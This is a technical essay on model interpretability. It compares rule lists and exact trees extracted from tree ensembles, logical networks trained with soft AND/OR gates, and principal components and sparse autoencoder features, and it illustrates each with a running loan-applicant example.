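A lender that already has an accurate ensemble may prefer to replace it with one simpler model. *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (Deng, 2014) presents a way to do this for ensembles such as random forests, whose trees train on random samples and vote on the answer. The method extracts the path conditions, shortens them, and puts some of them in an ordered list.

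To shorten a rule, inTrees deletes one condition at a time and checks the rule's error. If E₀ is the error before the deletion and E₋ᵢ the error without condition i, the relative increase is

decayᵢ = (E₋ᵢ − E₀) / max(E₀, s)

where s is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The condition goes if the increase is below a threshold such as 0.05. In one of Deng's examples, a three-condition rule has an error of 0.10. Without its third condition the error would be 0.20, an increase of 100%, so that condition stays. Without the second it would be 0.104, an increase of 4%, so that one goes.

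A toy problem shows why trees need this treatment. A coach picks 10 of 20 players, and the team wins if it includes player 1 or player 2 but not both. The other 18 make no difference. From 100 simulated games, a forest of 100 trees produced 1,835 distinct conditions. One of them, "player 1 out AND player 2 out AND player 19 out", always correctly predicts "lose", but player 19 is irrelevant. Deleting "player 19 out" raised the share of games the rule covers from 7% to 22% and added no errors.

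To build its list, inTrees picks the rule with the lowest error, removes the cases it covers, re-evaluates the remaining rules on the remaining cases, and repeats. The first rule that a case satisfies gives the prediction. For the team problem, the whole list was three lines long: a team with player 2 but not player 1 wins, a team with player 1 but not player 2 wins, and any other team loses.

On 20 real datasets, the lists had significantly lower error than a single decision tree on 13 and significantly higher error on 5. Deng did not compare the lists with the forests they came from, so these results show that the lists predict reasonably well but not that they behave like the forests. There is little reason to expect close agreement, because the method chooses rules for how well they predict the real outcomes, and a pruned rule covers cases that the original path did not.

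### A single tree that matches exactly

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, set a much stricter requirement. They look for the smallest decision tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble for every possible input, including combinations of values that never occur in the data.

The key is that an ensemble has only finitely many cut-offs. If the lender's forest uses three cut-offs for missed payments, four for savings and five for income, they divide the space of applicants into 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 boxes. All the applicants in one box get the same result on every test, so the forest's prediction is constant within a box. The algorithm then works on regions made of boxes. A region whose boxes all have the same prediction needs no tests. For any other region R,

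depth(R) = min [1 + max(depth(R_left), depth(R_right))]

where the minimum is over all the ways to cut R in two. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Even checking that a given tree matches the ensemble is NP-hard.

An exact copy can be large because a single tree may need many leaves to represent a vote. Suppose seven trees each test one condition, the conditions are independent of each other, and the majority wins. The seven trees have 14 leaves in total. A single tree needs 70, because it has to continue down each branch until four of the results agree, with a separate leaf for each way of getting there.

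Vidal and colleagues tested their algorithm on forests of ten trees, each at most three tests deep. The table gives the average number of leaves. They made each pruned tree by taking the shallowest exact tree and removing every split that had no training cases on one side.

| Dataset | Forest, all ten trees | Shallowest exact tree | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
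| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

Exact trees vary widely in size relative to the forests they reproduce. On three of the six datasets, including credit, the exact tree with the fewest leaves is smaller than the forest. On breast cancer it has nearly 15 times as many leaves, and *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) warns that a born-again tree can grow too large to interpret. Even in a large tree, as Lipton noted, a single path can be short. The shallowest exact trees were about nine tests deep on average, whereas following one case through all ten trees of the forest can take 30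 tests and a count of votes.

The pruned tree agrees with the forest on every training case, but it is no longer guaranteed to agree on new ones, because a new case may fall in a region that pruning merged with its neighbour. Some of those regions contain only impossible cases, such as pregnant male patients, and losing them does no harm, but others contain cases that are just rare. Average accuracy on new cases fell only from 0.804 to 0.803, and the largest drop was from 0.953 to 0.946, on breast cancer.

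These forests were also small compared with a standard software default of 500 trees. The time needed for the exact search grows exponentially with the number of variables. Vidal and colleagues offer a faster version that still matches the forest on every input but no longer finds the smallest tree. It took 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 234 seconds for the search that minimises leaves, and its trees had about 20% more leaves than the minimum.

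### Approximate copies

Approximate extraction instead fixes the size of the new model and accepts whatever disagreement results. Bastani and colleagues, who also tested their trees on graduate students, generate artificial cases, have the original model label them, and grow a tree of a chosen size on those labels. The artificial cases matter because few real ones reach the deeper nodes of a tree. They measured agreement with the original model on held-out cases using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. When the original model was a random forest, their trees scored 0.957 on a breast cancer dataset and 0.900 on a prostate cancer dataset. Trees from an ordinary decision-tree algorithm scored 0.945 and 0.818.

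A simplified copy of a forest can match its predictions but reach them in a different way. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods of simplifying a forest on 11 simulated problems and 67 real datasets. It measured how closely each method matched the forest's predictions and how closely it matched the forest's use of variables. Methods that did well on one measure often did less well on the other. On the team problem described above, RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best but used a noticeably different set of variables. Across the real datasets, selecting the forest's most typical tree gave the best match in variables, but for numerical outcomes that tree matched the forest's predictions comparatively poorly. For classification, inTrees had the best average rank on matching predictions.

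RuleFit did poorly in several of these comparisons, but it was severely restricted. To make the methods comparable in size, Mairhöfer and colleagues allowed it about nine conditions and linear terms in total, whereas the Boston model had 215 terms. They also trained it on the forest's predictions. RuleFit grew new trees from those predictions, so its rules were not paths in the forest.

A rule can therefore describe one model exactly and another only approximately. If a lender replaces its forest with an inTrees list, the rules are exactly what the list computes. If the lender keeps using the forest and gives applicants the list as an explanation, the rules only approximate the forest, and some applicants will get reasons that the forest did not use.

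### Reading one path

For a unit taken from a tree path, the literal form of premise 1 holds because the printed condition is the computation. A deep path can still give a short rule, since tests on the same variable can be combined. For example, "missed payments > 2 AND missed payments > 4" is just "missed payments > 4". Bastani and colleagues point out that a path needs at most one lower and one upper limit for each variable, so with the lender's three variables, no path needs more than six inequalities. Real rules can still be long enough to take some effort to read. In 13 of Deng's 20 datasets, the most accurate rule that covered at least a tenth of the cases had four or more conditions.

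A reader can know exactly when a unit is on without knowing why each condition is there. Every path below the root includes the root's test. The lender's r₃, for example, is "missed payments ≤ 2 AND income < 1,500". Low income may matter just as much for applicants with more missed payments, but the tree tested savings for that group because savings separated them better, and it did not go on to test income. A loan officer might still take r₃ to mean that low income matters mainly for people with good payment records.

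The Player 19 condition is a clearer case of the same problem. It is not redundant in Siala and colleagues' sense, because deleting it tripled the number of games the rule covered. It affects when the unit is on but has no bearing on who wins. Pruning of the inTrees kind can remove such conditions. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes that RuleFit and several related methods cannot shorten the rules they select. That paper's own method can, which lets it keep mostly short rules alongside a few deeper ones.

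The Boston rule for Back Bay and Beacon Hill probably contains a condition of this sort. It requires more than 17.9 pupils per teacher, probably just because this helps to single out five unusual neighbourhoods. Crowded classrooms are unlikely to make houses expensive, and another rule in the same model lowers the price where that ratio is high. Correlated variables add to the problem. If income and savings rise and fall together, a tree can use a combination of the two to represent an effect that belongs to only one of them. Friedman and Popescu call this a spurious interaction, and discourage it by favouring further splits on variables that a path has already used.

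Near-duplicate thresholds are harder to notice because each rule looks fine on its own. In the Boston model, "rooms > 6.62 AND nitric oxide < 0.67" adds $2,260, and the same rule with 6.64 rooms adds $1,300. The second rule never applies without the first, and about nine in ten neighbourhoods that satisfy the first also satisfy the second. Their total increase is $3,560, which the list doesn't show. Boosted trees can split a variable at many more thresholds. In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) describes a hypothetical heart-disease model in which one exercise-test measurement occurs in 30 trees at 15 different thresholds. Krishnamoorthy avoids this by letting each input variable appear in only one tree and then refitting all the leaf weights jointly with an L1 penalty. On 12 medical datasets, this left between 9 and 87 times fewer conditions and terms to inspect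 than a standard boosted ensemble, though on three of them RuleFit needed about as few or fewer.

A rule's weight is the hardest part to interpret on its own, because it measures what the rule adds given all the other rules in the model. Suppose the lender's model gives a weight of 0.5 to "missed payments > 2 AND savings < 1,000" and also 0.5 to "missed payments > 2 AND savings ≥ 1,000". Together, the two rules add 0.5 for anyone with more than two missed payments, whatever their savings, yet a loan officer who saw only one of them would reasonably conclude that savings affect the decision. Friedman and Popescu recognised this problem in 2008, and they analyse the full prediction equation instead of its individual rules to find out which variables interact.

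## Units trained as logical AND and OR gates

A decision tree adds its conditions one test at a time, so every path starts with the root's test. A network can avoid this if each hidden unit is set in advance as an AND or an OR and training determines its conditions.

Networks usually train by gradient descent, which calculates how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient) and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. But a rule either includes a condition or leaves it out, and gradient descent can't adjust that choice in small steps. Logical networks therefore train with soft gates, which allow a condition to be partly in a rule.

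### Soft gates

Many recent logical networks use gates that Ali Payani and Faramarz Fekri proposed in 2019. Each input h is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not, and each has a weight w between 0 and 1:

Conj = Π (1 − wⱼ(1 − hⱼ))

Disj = 1 − Π (1 − hⱼwⱼ)

Both products run over all the inputs j. In Conj, an input with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect. An input with weight 1 contributes a factor of h, which makes the product 0 if the condition is false. When every weight is 0 or 1, Conj is an ordinary AND of the inputs with weight 1, and Disj is an ordinary OR of them.

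Suppose one of the lender's units has three inputs: "missed payments > 2", "savings < 1,000" and "income < 1,500". The table gives the values of both gates for applicants A, B and C and two new applicants, D and E. D has missed four payments but has savings of 2,000 and an income of 2,000. E has missed none and has savings of 3,000 and an income of 1,200.

| Applicant | Inputs | AND, weights 1, 1, 0 | AND, weights 0.72, 0.6, 0.3 | OR, weights 1, 1, 0 | OR, weights 0.72, 0.6, 0.3 |
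|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.89 |
| B | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.80 |
| C | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.72 |
| D | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.72 |
| E | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.30 |

With weights of 1, 1 and 0, the AND unit is the lender's original rule, and a reader can ignore income. With the fractional weights, each failed condition multiplies the unit's value by 1 − w, which is 0.28 for missed payments, 0.4 for savings and 0.7 for income. Applicant C fails only the missed-payments condition and gets 0.28. Applicant D fails the other two and gets 0.4 × 0.7, which is also 0.28. A reader can't tell from the value which conditions failed, just as they couldn't tell an applicant's problem from the embedding unit's 0.82. The two units are mathematically similar because logarithms turn products into sums, so for true-or-false inputs, the logarithm of a soft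 AND is a weighted sum of the failed conditions.

In an example from Perreault and colleagues, weights can also be negative, which means that a condition must be false. An AND unit has weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". They interpret each weight as a probability that the condition belongs in the definition, so the unit represents something that is likely a ball, probably not green and just possibly heavy. Rounding the weights to 1, −1 and 0 gives "a ball that is not green".

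### When rounding breaks the network

Witold Pedrycz defined the first AND and OR neurons in 1993, according to Perreault and colleagues. A year later, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik used ordinary neurons instead, encoding expert knowledge as rules in a network's starting weights and then training it on data. The encoding worked, but nobody could read the rules back after training because the network had formed a distributed representation, which spreads each piece of information over many units.

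Soft gates are easy to turn into readable rules by rounding their weights, but the rules may not behave like the network. Suppose an AND unit has ten inputs, each with a weight of 0.4. If all ten conditions are false, its value is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so it is practically off. Rounding changes every weight to 0, leaving an AND with no conditions, which is always on.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much performance is lost when a trained network's weights are rounded to produce rules, using 12 datasets, in *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization*. Their model, Concept Rule Sets, alternates layers of AND units with layers of OR units. An OR over several conjunctions is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), the form of an ordinary rule set. The soft network, trained in the usual way, had an average F1 score of 84.40 out of 100, while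 the rules produced by rounding its weights at 0.5 averaged 47.31. On a dataset of nursery-school applications, the score fell from 98.02 to 12.69.

Their remedy was random binarization. During training, they rounded a random subset of the weights and held it fixed while the others adjusted. They then restored the original values and picked another subset. This forces each weight to work alongside rounded ones. The rules from networks trained this way averaged 86.98, higher than the soft network's score without random binarization. They attribute the improvement to less overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the training data), since rounding a weight to 0 temporarily removes a connection.

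In 2021, Wang and colleagues reported that the rules their earlier method produced from a large network could still behave quite differently from the network itself. They therefore trained their new model, the Rule-based Representation Learner, on the errors that the rounded rules make.

### Vanishing gradients

Before rounding becomes an issue, the soft network has to learn something, and the product in Conj gets in the way. The gradient for weight i is

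∂Conj/∂wᵢ = −(1 − hᵢ) × Π (1 − wⱼ(1 − hⱼ)), with the product over all j ≠ i

Every other input contributes a factor between 0 and 1. This matters little with the lender's three inputs, but with 100 inputs whose factors are all 0.9, the product of the other 99 is about 0.00003, so the weight hardly moves. Concept Rule Sets started all weights between 0 and 0.1 to keep the factors close to 1, but this was not enough for data with hundreds of features.

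The Rule-based Representation Learner passes the product through a function that shrinks much more slowly:

P(v) = 1 / (1 − log v)

P(1) is still 1, and P(v) still approaches 0 as v does, so the unit continues to act as a logical gate near 0 and 1. In the example with 100 inputs, the unit's value rises from about 0.00003 to about 0.09, and the gradient becomes nearly 300 times larger. Wang and colleagues also add a tiny constant to each factor, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined.

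In experiments, the original gates failed on a large dataset of phone-sensor readings, while the new ones worked on every dataset tested. The original gates did work on a dataset of Facebook pages with 4,714 features, fewer than 30 of which are true of any one page. A false input contributes a factor of exactly 1 to an OR gate's product, so few factors could shrink the product on that dataset.

### Grafting the gradient

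The remaining obstacle is that the weights have to end up as 0 or 1. One common technique rounds the weights and calculates the gradient at the rounded values. For an AND gate with binary inputs, the gradient for a condition's weight is zero unless that condition is false and every other condition in the rule is true. This almost never happens early in training, so nearly all the gradients are zero.

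Wang and colleagues' solution, gradient grafting, combines two versions of the model. The soft version has weights θ and output Ŷ. The discrete version rounds the same weights at 0.5 and has output Ȳ. Each training step updates the soft weights by

θᵗ⁺¹ = θᵗ − η × ∂L(Ȳ)/∂Ȳ × ∂Ŷ/∂θᵗ

where L is the error and η sets the size of the step. The middle term depends on how wrong the discrete model is. The last term comes from the soft model and indicates which weights to move, and in which direction.

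For simplicity, this example treats the unit with weights 0.72, 0.6 and 0.3 as the whole model and uses the original soft AND. Applicant D missed four payments and defaulted, so the right answer is 1.

1. The rounded weights are 1, 1 and 0. The discrete model is "missed payments > 2 AND savings < 1,000", which gives 0 for D.
2. With the error L = ½(Ȳ − 1)², the middle term is Ȳ − 1 = −1.
3. In the soft model, the gradient is 0 for the weight on missed payments, because D meets that condition. It is −0.7 for savings and −0.4 for income.
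4. With a large step of η = 0.2, the weight on savings falls by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, from 0.6 to 0.46. The weight on income falls from 0.3 to 0.22.

The weight on savings is now below 0.5, so savings drop out of the rule. The rule becomes "missed payments > 2", which gives the correct output for D. If the discrete model had already been correct for D, the middle term would have been 0 and no weight would have changed, even though the soft unit's value for D was only 0.28.

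Grafting becomes less reliable as layers are added, because the soft and discrete outputs differ more with each one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* that networks with four logical layers did not train well this way. They fixed this by giving each soft layer the discrete outputs of the layer below, so that the differences no longer accumulate.

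### Where the cut-offs come from

AND and OR gates need true-or-false inputs, but savings are a number. The network's first layer, the binarization layer, draws lower and upper bounds at random from the range of each numerical variable. For the lender, these might include "savings > 212", "savings > 3,480" and "savings < 1,130", with 5, 10 or 50 bounds of each type. Training leaves the bounds fixed and selects among them by setting the weights that connect them to the gates. An AND gate that selects "savings > 212" and "savings < 1,130" is true only when savings are between those two values.

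The cut-offs in the finished rules can therefore look more meaningful than they are. A rule with "savings < 1,130" does not imply that risk changes at 1,130, since this may just have been the most useful of the randomly drawn bounds.

One or more logical layers sit between the binarization layer and the linear output layer, and each contains both AND units and OR units. A unit in a second logical layer can be an OR of ANDs or an AND of ORs. Having both forms available can keep a rule short enough to state in a sentence. For example, an AND of ten pairs, "(a₁ OR a₂) AND (a₃ OR a₄) AND …", has 20 conditions. Wang and colleagues point out that for n pairs, the equivalent formula in DNF (an OR of ANDs) has n × 2ⁿ conditions, which is 10,240 here.

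### A bank's rule

One of the datasets in the 2021 paper covers 45,211 people whom a bank telephoned to sell a term deposit, a savings account with a fixed term. The paper prints five rules from a model that predicts who will sign up. The one with the highest weight, 0.995, is

−122.5 < balance < 2606.1 AND marital = married AND campaign < 5 AND poutcome = success AND previous > 0

Here "campaign" is the number of times the bank has contacted the client in the current campaign, "previous" is the number of contacts before it, and "poutcome" is the outcome of the last campaign. The rule picks out married clients with a modest balance who signed up last time and whom the bank has contacted fewer than five times. If all the conditions hold, the unit outputs 1 and the output layer adds 0.995 to the score for signing up. The unit adds nothing for a client with a balance of 3,000, whatever the rest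 of the client's record shows.

Anyone with the list of variables can apply this rule, but two features could mislead a reader. First, the condition "previous > 0" is almost certainly redundant, because a client who said yes in an earlier campaign must have been contacted before the current one. Wang and colleagues recommend simplification steps that remove rules that never switch on and rules made redundant by another rule, but these steps do not check for redundant conditions within a rule. Second, the balance limits come from the random draw. The bound of −122.5 appears again in another of the five rules, and 7016.7 appears in two.

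The paper summarizes the five rules by saying that "middle-aged married persons with low balance" are more likely to sign up. This is looser than the rules, since only three mention marriage, and one of those three requires a balance above 1757.2. The rules are exact, but a person who summarizes them in a sentence is again writing a description that may not be faithful.

Some published rules are simpler. The 2023 paper prints a complete model that predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease. Its six rules have one to three conditions each, such as a brain-scan measurement above 1.222 together with an entorhinal cortex (a region involved in memory) of at most 3,874 cubic millimetres. Rules in the 2021 paper can be far longer. They averaged about 38 conditions on the Facebook pages and about 35 on a set of clothing images, but fewer than 13 on each of the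 other 11 datasets.

### Other ways to reach a strict rule

Perreault and colleagues' Neural Logic Networks drop the linear output layer. A layer of AND units feeds one OR unit per class, so one active rule is enough to predict its class. A single weight between −1 and 1 covers both a condition and its opposite. Each rule also has a bias that estimates how often the class applies when the rule's conditions hold. Units that stop learning get new random weights at the end of each pass through the data.

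These networks train with soft weights and round them afterwards. The procedure takes one weight at a time, tries both 0 and the nearer of 1 and −1, and keeps whichever gives the lower error on the training data, rather than rounding at a fixed threshold. It then retrains the cut-offs and deletes any weight whose removal does not increase the error. This last step could remove a condition like "previous > 0". The procedure takes extra time because it tests each weight separately on the full training data.

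The cut-offs stay soft. A condition such as "haemoglobin < 14.9" is an S-shaped curve, so a reading of exactly 14.9 counts as half true. As a result, a kidney-disease model that Perreault and colleagues assembled from five trained networks kept 11 rules, although four were enough to classify all 400 patients correctly. The extra rules push the partly true values closer to 1, so they have a function in the network but would puzzle a reader who took every condition to be either true or false.

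Xu, Walter and Vreeken (2025), in *Neural Rule Lists*, harden the cut-offs as well. In their method, NeuRules, the soft version of "savings < 1,000" is

1 / (1 + e^((savings − 1,000)/t))

where t is a temperature that falls during training. For an applicant with savings of 900, the condition is 0.73 true at t = 100 and 0.993 true at t = 20. Unlike the Rule-based Representation Learner, NeuRules moves each cut-off during training, and each rule has its own. It also learns a priority for every rule, so that the result is an ordered list in which the first rule that applies makes the prediction.

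NeuRules addresses vanishing gradients by adding a small amount of slack to its soft AND. The soft AND is a weighted harmonic mean, which would otherwise drop to zero when any included condition is false. The slack keeps it slightly above zero so that training can still remove that condition. Without the slack, F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell by 0.35 on average. When training ends, NeuRules fixes the cut-offs, puts every condition with a positive weight into its rule, and sorts the rules by priority. The result is a strict rule list with no soft conditions.

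Other research aims for speed instead of readability. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes deep differentiable logic gate networks, in which each node learns which of the 16 possible two-input gates to use and is fixed to its most probable gate after training. These networks classify images very efficiently. Every unit computes an exact logical function, but many layers of gates over pixels have the same problem as the two-pixel rule, on a much larger scale.

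### Which version makes the decision

Premise 1, that a person can read a rule-like unit from its definition, depends on which version of the network the lender runs. In the Rule-based Representation Learner, the soft version is used only for training. The discrete version makes the predictions and produced the published accuracy figures, so a printed rule is exactly what the hidden unit computes, as it is for a tree path. The same is true of Concept Rule Sets, and of NeuRules after its final conversion. In Neural Logic Networks, the printed rule shows exactly which conditions the unit uses, but it only approximates what the unit computes near a numerical cut-off.

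If the lender runs the soft version but prints the rounded rules, the printed rules only summarize the model. For example, the unit with weights 0.72, 0.6 and 0.3 would print as "missed payments > 2 AND savings < 1,000". Applicant A meets both conditions and gets 0.70. If A's income fell from 2,400 to 1,400, the unit's value would rise to 1, so a loan officer who read the printed rule and told A that income played no part in this unit would be wrong. The drop from 84.40 to 47.31 for Concept Rule Sets without random binarization shows how misleading such summaries can be.

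Older neuro-fuzzy systems, which combine partly true conditions, usually belong in this second group. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) notes that ANFIS, a well-known example, has no step that turns its continuous parameters into exact logical operations. In that paper's networks, training pushes the weights to −1, 0 or 1 so that each neuron matches a logical operation.

Discrete weights make the rule faithful to the unit, but the rule may still be long, include conditions that have no effect, or use variables the reader doesn't understand. Discrete weights also don't determine what counts as a condition.

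### Conditions that are weighted sums

Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles*, let a condition contain a learned sum of several variables. Their example predicts whether a banknote is forged from two statistics of its image, variance and skewness. A conventional rule ensemble needs two rules with four inequalities between them. Their method, LLTBoost, needs one:

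2.81 × variance + 1.5 × skewness ≥ −0.28

When this holds, the model's score falls by 3.85, from 1.79 to −2.06. The boundary between real and forged notes runs diagonally across the two variables, and ordinary conditions can only approximate a diagonal with steps. To keep the sums short, LLTBoost adds another variable only if it significantly improves predictions on held-out data. It matched the error of the other methods with less complexity on all ten benchmark datasets, and cut complexity by more than half on seven.

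That result depends on how Behzadimanesh and colleagues count complexity. They score each rule by adding its number of cut-offs to its number of nonzero weights. The banknote rule has one cut-off and two nonzero weights, so it scores 3. An ordinary conjunction of two conditions, such as the lender's, has two of each and scores 4. By this count, a weighted sum of two variables is simpler than an AND of two conditions. The count does not distinguish between adding variables and joining them with AND, which is the distinction in dispute.

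Such a unit is a borderline case between a rule and an embedding. It is either on or off, and its printed condition is exactly what it computes, so it passes the same test of faithfulness as any other rule-like unit. But consider what the lender would get by cutting its embedding unit at a threshold:

0.9 × missed payments − 0.7 × savings − 0.4 × income ≥ 1.3

with savings and income in thousands, as before. The left side is 1.32 for each of applicants A, B and C, so the unit is on for all three and hides the differences between them, just as the original embedding unit did. A loan officer who sees that it is on knows only that the total is high enough, and has to look at the applicant's figures to find out why.

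## What can be read in principal components, autoencoder codes and deep units

Premise 2 is that people cannot read an embedding unit as well as a rule-like one. How true this is depends heavily on the embedding. A principal component of two variables can be about as readable as a rule, while a unit deep in a network may have no short description.

### A principal component of two variables

Suppose the lender rescales income and savings so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Their covariance matrix C then has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). PCA looks for directions w that this matrix stretches without turning:

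Cw = λw

The number λ is the variance of the data along that direction. Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (1.8, 1.8), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.2, −0.2), so the two variances are 1.8 and 0.2. Scaling each direction to length 1 gives the components:

first component = 0.71 × income + 0.71 × savings

second component = 0.71 × income − 0.71 × savings

The first component accounts for 1.8 of the total variance of 2, or 90%. Most loan officers would correctly read it as "wealth". In a weighted sum, high savings can make up for a low income, but this rarely causes confusion here because income and savings are usually high or low together. The second component measures how far they differ and accounts for only 10% of the variance.

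To justify this reading, a reader needs to know the first component's share of the variance as well as its weights. Two rescaled variables each get a weight of 0.71 whenever their correlation is positive, however weak it is. If the correlation were 0.1, the first component would account for only 55% of the variance, and many applicants with a high score for "wealth" would have a good income but little saved.

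When a rule and a principal component each use only two variables, the rule has only a small advantage. If "income > 3,000 AND savings > 5,000" is true, both are high. A high score on the component doesn't guarantee that, but it does show how wealthy the applicant is.

### Fifty variables

A principal component of fifty variables can be easy to read even though it has fifty weights. If every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.8, the first component would give each variable a weight of 0.14 and account for 80% of the variance. It would be proportional to their average, and one word might describe it.

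A principal component is harder to interpret when its weights are uneven. PCA scales a component's weights so that their squares add up to 1. Suppose five weights are 0.3 and the other 45 are about 0.11. The five large weights contribute 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 of the total, so a reader who names the component after them ignores more than half of it.

Later components are even harder to interpret. PCA keeps the weights of different components at right angles, so multiplying them variable by variable and adding the products gives zero. If the first component has only positive weights, every later one must have some positive and some negative weights. After "wealth", the lender might get a component with positive weights on savings, pension payments and years at the same address, and negative weights on rent, card spending and number of children. To interpret a high value, a loan officer has to compare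 one long list of variables with another.

PCA sometimes does not determine a unique set of components. If all fifty variables had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the first component would explain 12% of the variance and the other 49 would explain equal shares of the rest. Any rotation of those 49 directions would serve equally well, so the weights the software printed for them would be arbitrary.

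### Codes without fixed coordinates

In a linear autoencoder, this arbitrariness affects the whole code. The network compresses an input x into a code z = Wx and rebuilds it as x̂ = Vz, where W and V are matrices of weights. Take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace W with AW and V with VA⁻¹. The new reconstruction is

VA⁻¹AWx = VWx

which is the same as before for every input. Every number in the code may have changed, but the reconstruction error has not.

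Suppose the lender's autoencoder compresses income, savings and missed payments into two numbers, wealth and missed payments, both measured relative to the average. An applicant with low wealth and many missed payments might have the code (−1, 2). Another autoencoder could store the sum and difference of these numbers instead, giving the code (1, −3). Its decoder recovers wealth as (1 − 3)/2 = −1 and missed payments as (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Both codes contain the same information, but only the first has units that a loan officer could name. Each unit in the second depends on both wealth and missed payments, so the code is a small distributed representation.

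According to the MIT course notes, PCA is one optimal solution for a linear autoencoder, but by this argument there are infinitely many others. PCA singles out one by adding requirements about angles and variance, whereas ordinary autoencoder training optimizes only reconstruction. Deep autoencoders have the same freedom if the code sits between two linear steps, since those steps can absorb A and A⁻¹. An individual unit may then have no definite meaning, even if the code as a whole is highly informative.

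Rule-like units can't be mixed this way, because two units that are each 0 or 1 can sum to 2, which is neither true nor false.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many deep networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Most ways of mixing the units would therefore change what the network computes, but a single unit can still respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

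A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise. On this view, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. For instance, a network with two units could store three rare circumstances of the lender's applicants:

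| Circumstance | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Past bankruptcy | 1 | 0 |
| Recent inheritance | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Pending divorce | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer can still distinguish these circumstances. To detect an inheritance, it computes −0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2, which is about 1 for an inheritance and −0.5 or less for either of the others, and replaces negative values with 0. If an applicant has both a bankruptcy and an inheritance, the signal for each drops to 0.5, so the scheme works best when the circumstances rarely occur together. But neither unit has a simple meaning, because unit 1 responds to all three circumstances, and unit 2 rises for an inheritance and falls for a divorce.

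A unit with several triggers can still be readable if its definition lists them. An OR gate in a logical network, for example, could be defined as "bankruptcy OR divorce". Units in an ordinary deep network come with no such list, so people have to infer the triggers from examples and can miss one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, both so rare that a random sample of text would probably include neither.

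### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main attempt to recover such features and give each its own unit. If h is the list of a network's n activations for one input, an SAE computes

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The code z has many more entries than h, often 16 to 64 times as many. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W_d is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

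‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The penalty is the same L1 penalty that RuleFit applies to its rules, but here it acts on activations, so it limits how many features are active for each input. Some SAEs instead keep only the k largest activations and set the rest to zero.

An L1 penalty favours sparse codes, which have few active features. If the units are wealth and missed payments, an applicant with average wealth and two more missed payments than usual has the code (0, 2) and a penalty of 2. Replacing the units with their sum and difference, scaled to keep the code the same length, gives (1.4, −1.4) and raises the penalty to 2.8. For an applicant with the code (2, 2), however, the same change gives (2.8, 0) and lowers the penalty from 4 to 2.8. So the penalty favours the readable units only if most applicants stand out in one respect at a time. The features that make codes sparse need not be ones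 that people have words for.

### Separating clean events from noisy ones

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE with PCA on a model of data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records light produced by neutrinos. The model summarises each event in 256 numbers and predicts the direction the neutrino came from. The SAE used no labels and rewrote those numbers as 1,024 features, with 16 active on average.

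Physics data is useful here because researchers can measure what a feature is supposed to represent. Light pulses that the detector did not fully digitise are flagged "auxiliary" and are more likely to be noise. A clean event has few such pulses. PCA's tenth component combined cleanliness and auxiliary activity in one direction, whereas the SAE found separate features for them.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues scored features by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event with the property gets a higher value than one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The feature for bright, clean events scored 0.91, and the feature for auxiliary activity scored 0.84. After they matched events on brightness, number of pulses and other variables, the scores were 0.79 and 0.85. Adding artificial auxiliary pulses to events raised the value of the auxiliary feature and lowered that of the clean one, which is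 good evidence that the labels are right.

This is a gain in readability, though a smaller one than it seems. An SAE feature can't be negative, so the SAE needs two features to cover both ends of a scale that one principal component can cover with positive and negative values. Part of the separation may come from this constraint. The clean feature also mixes two properties, since among clean events it distinguishes bright ones from dim ones with an AUROC of 0.82.

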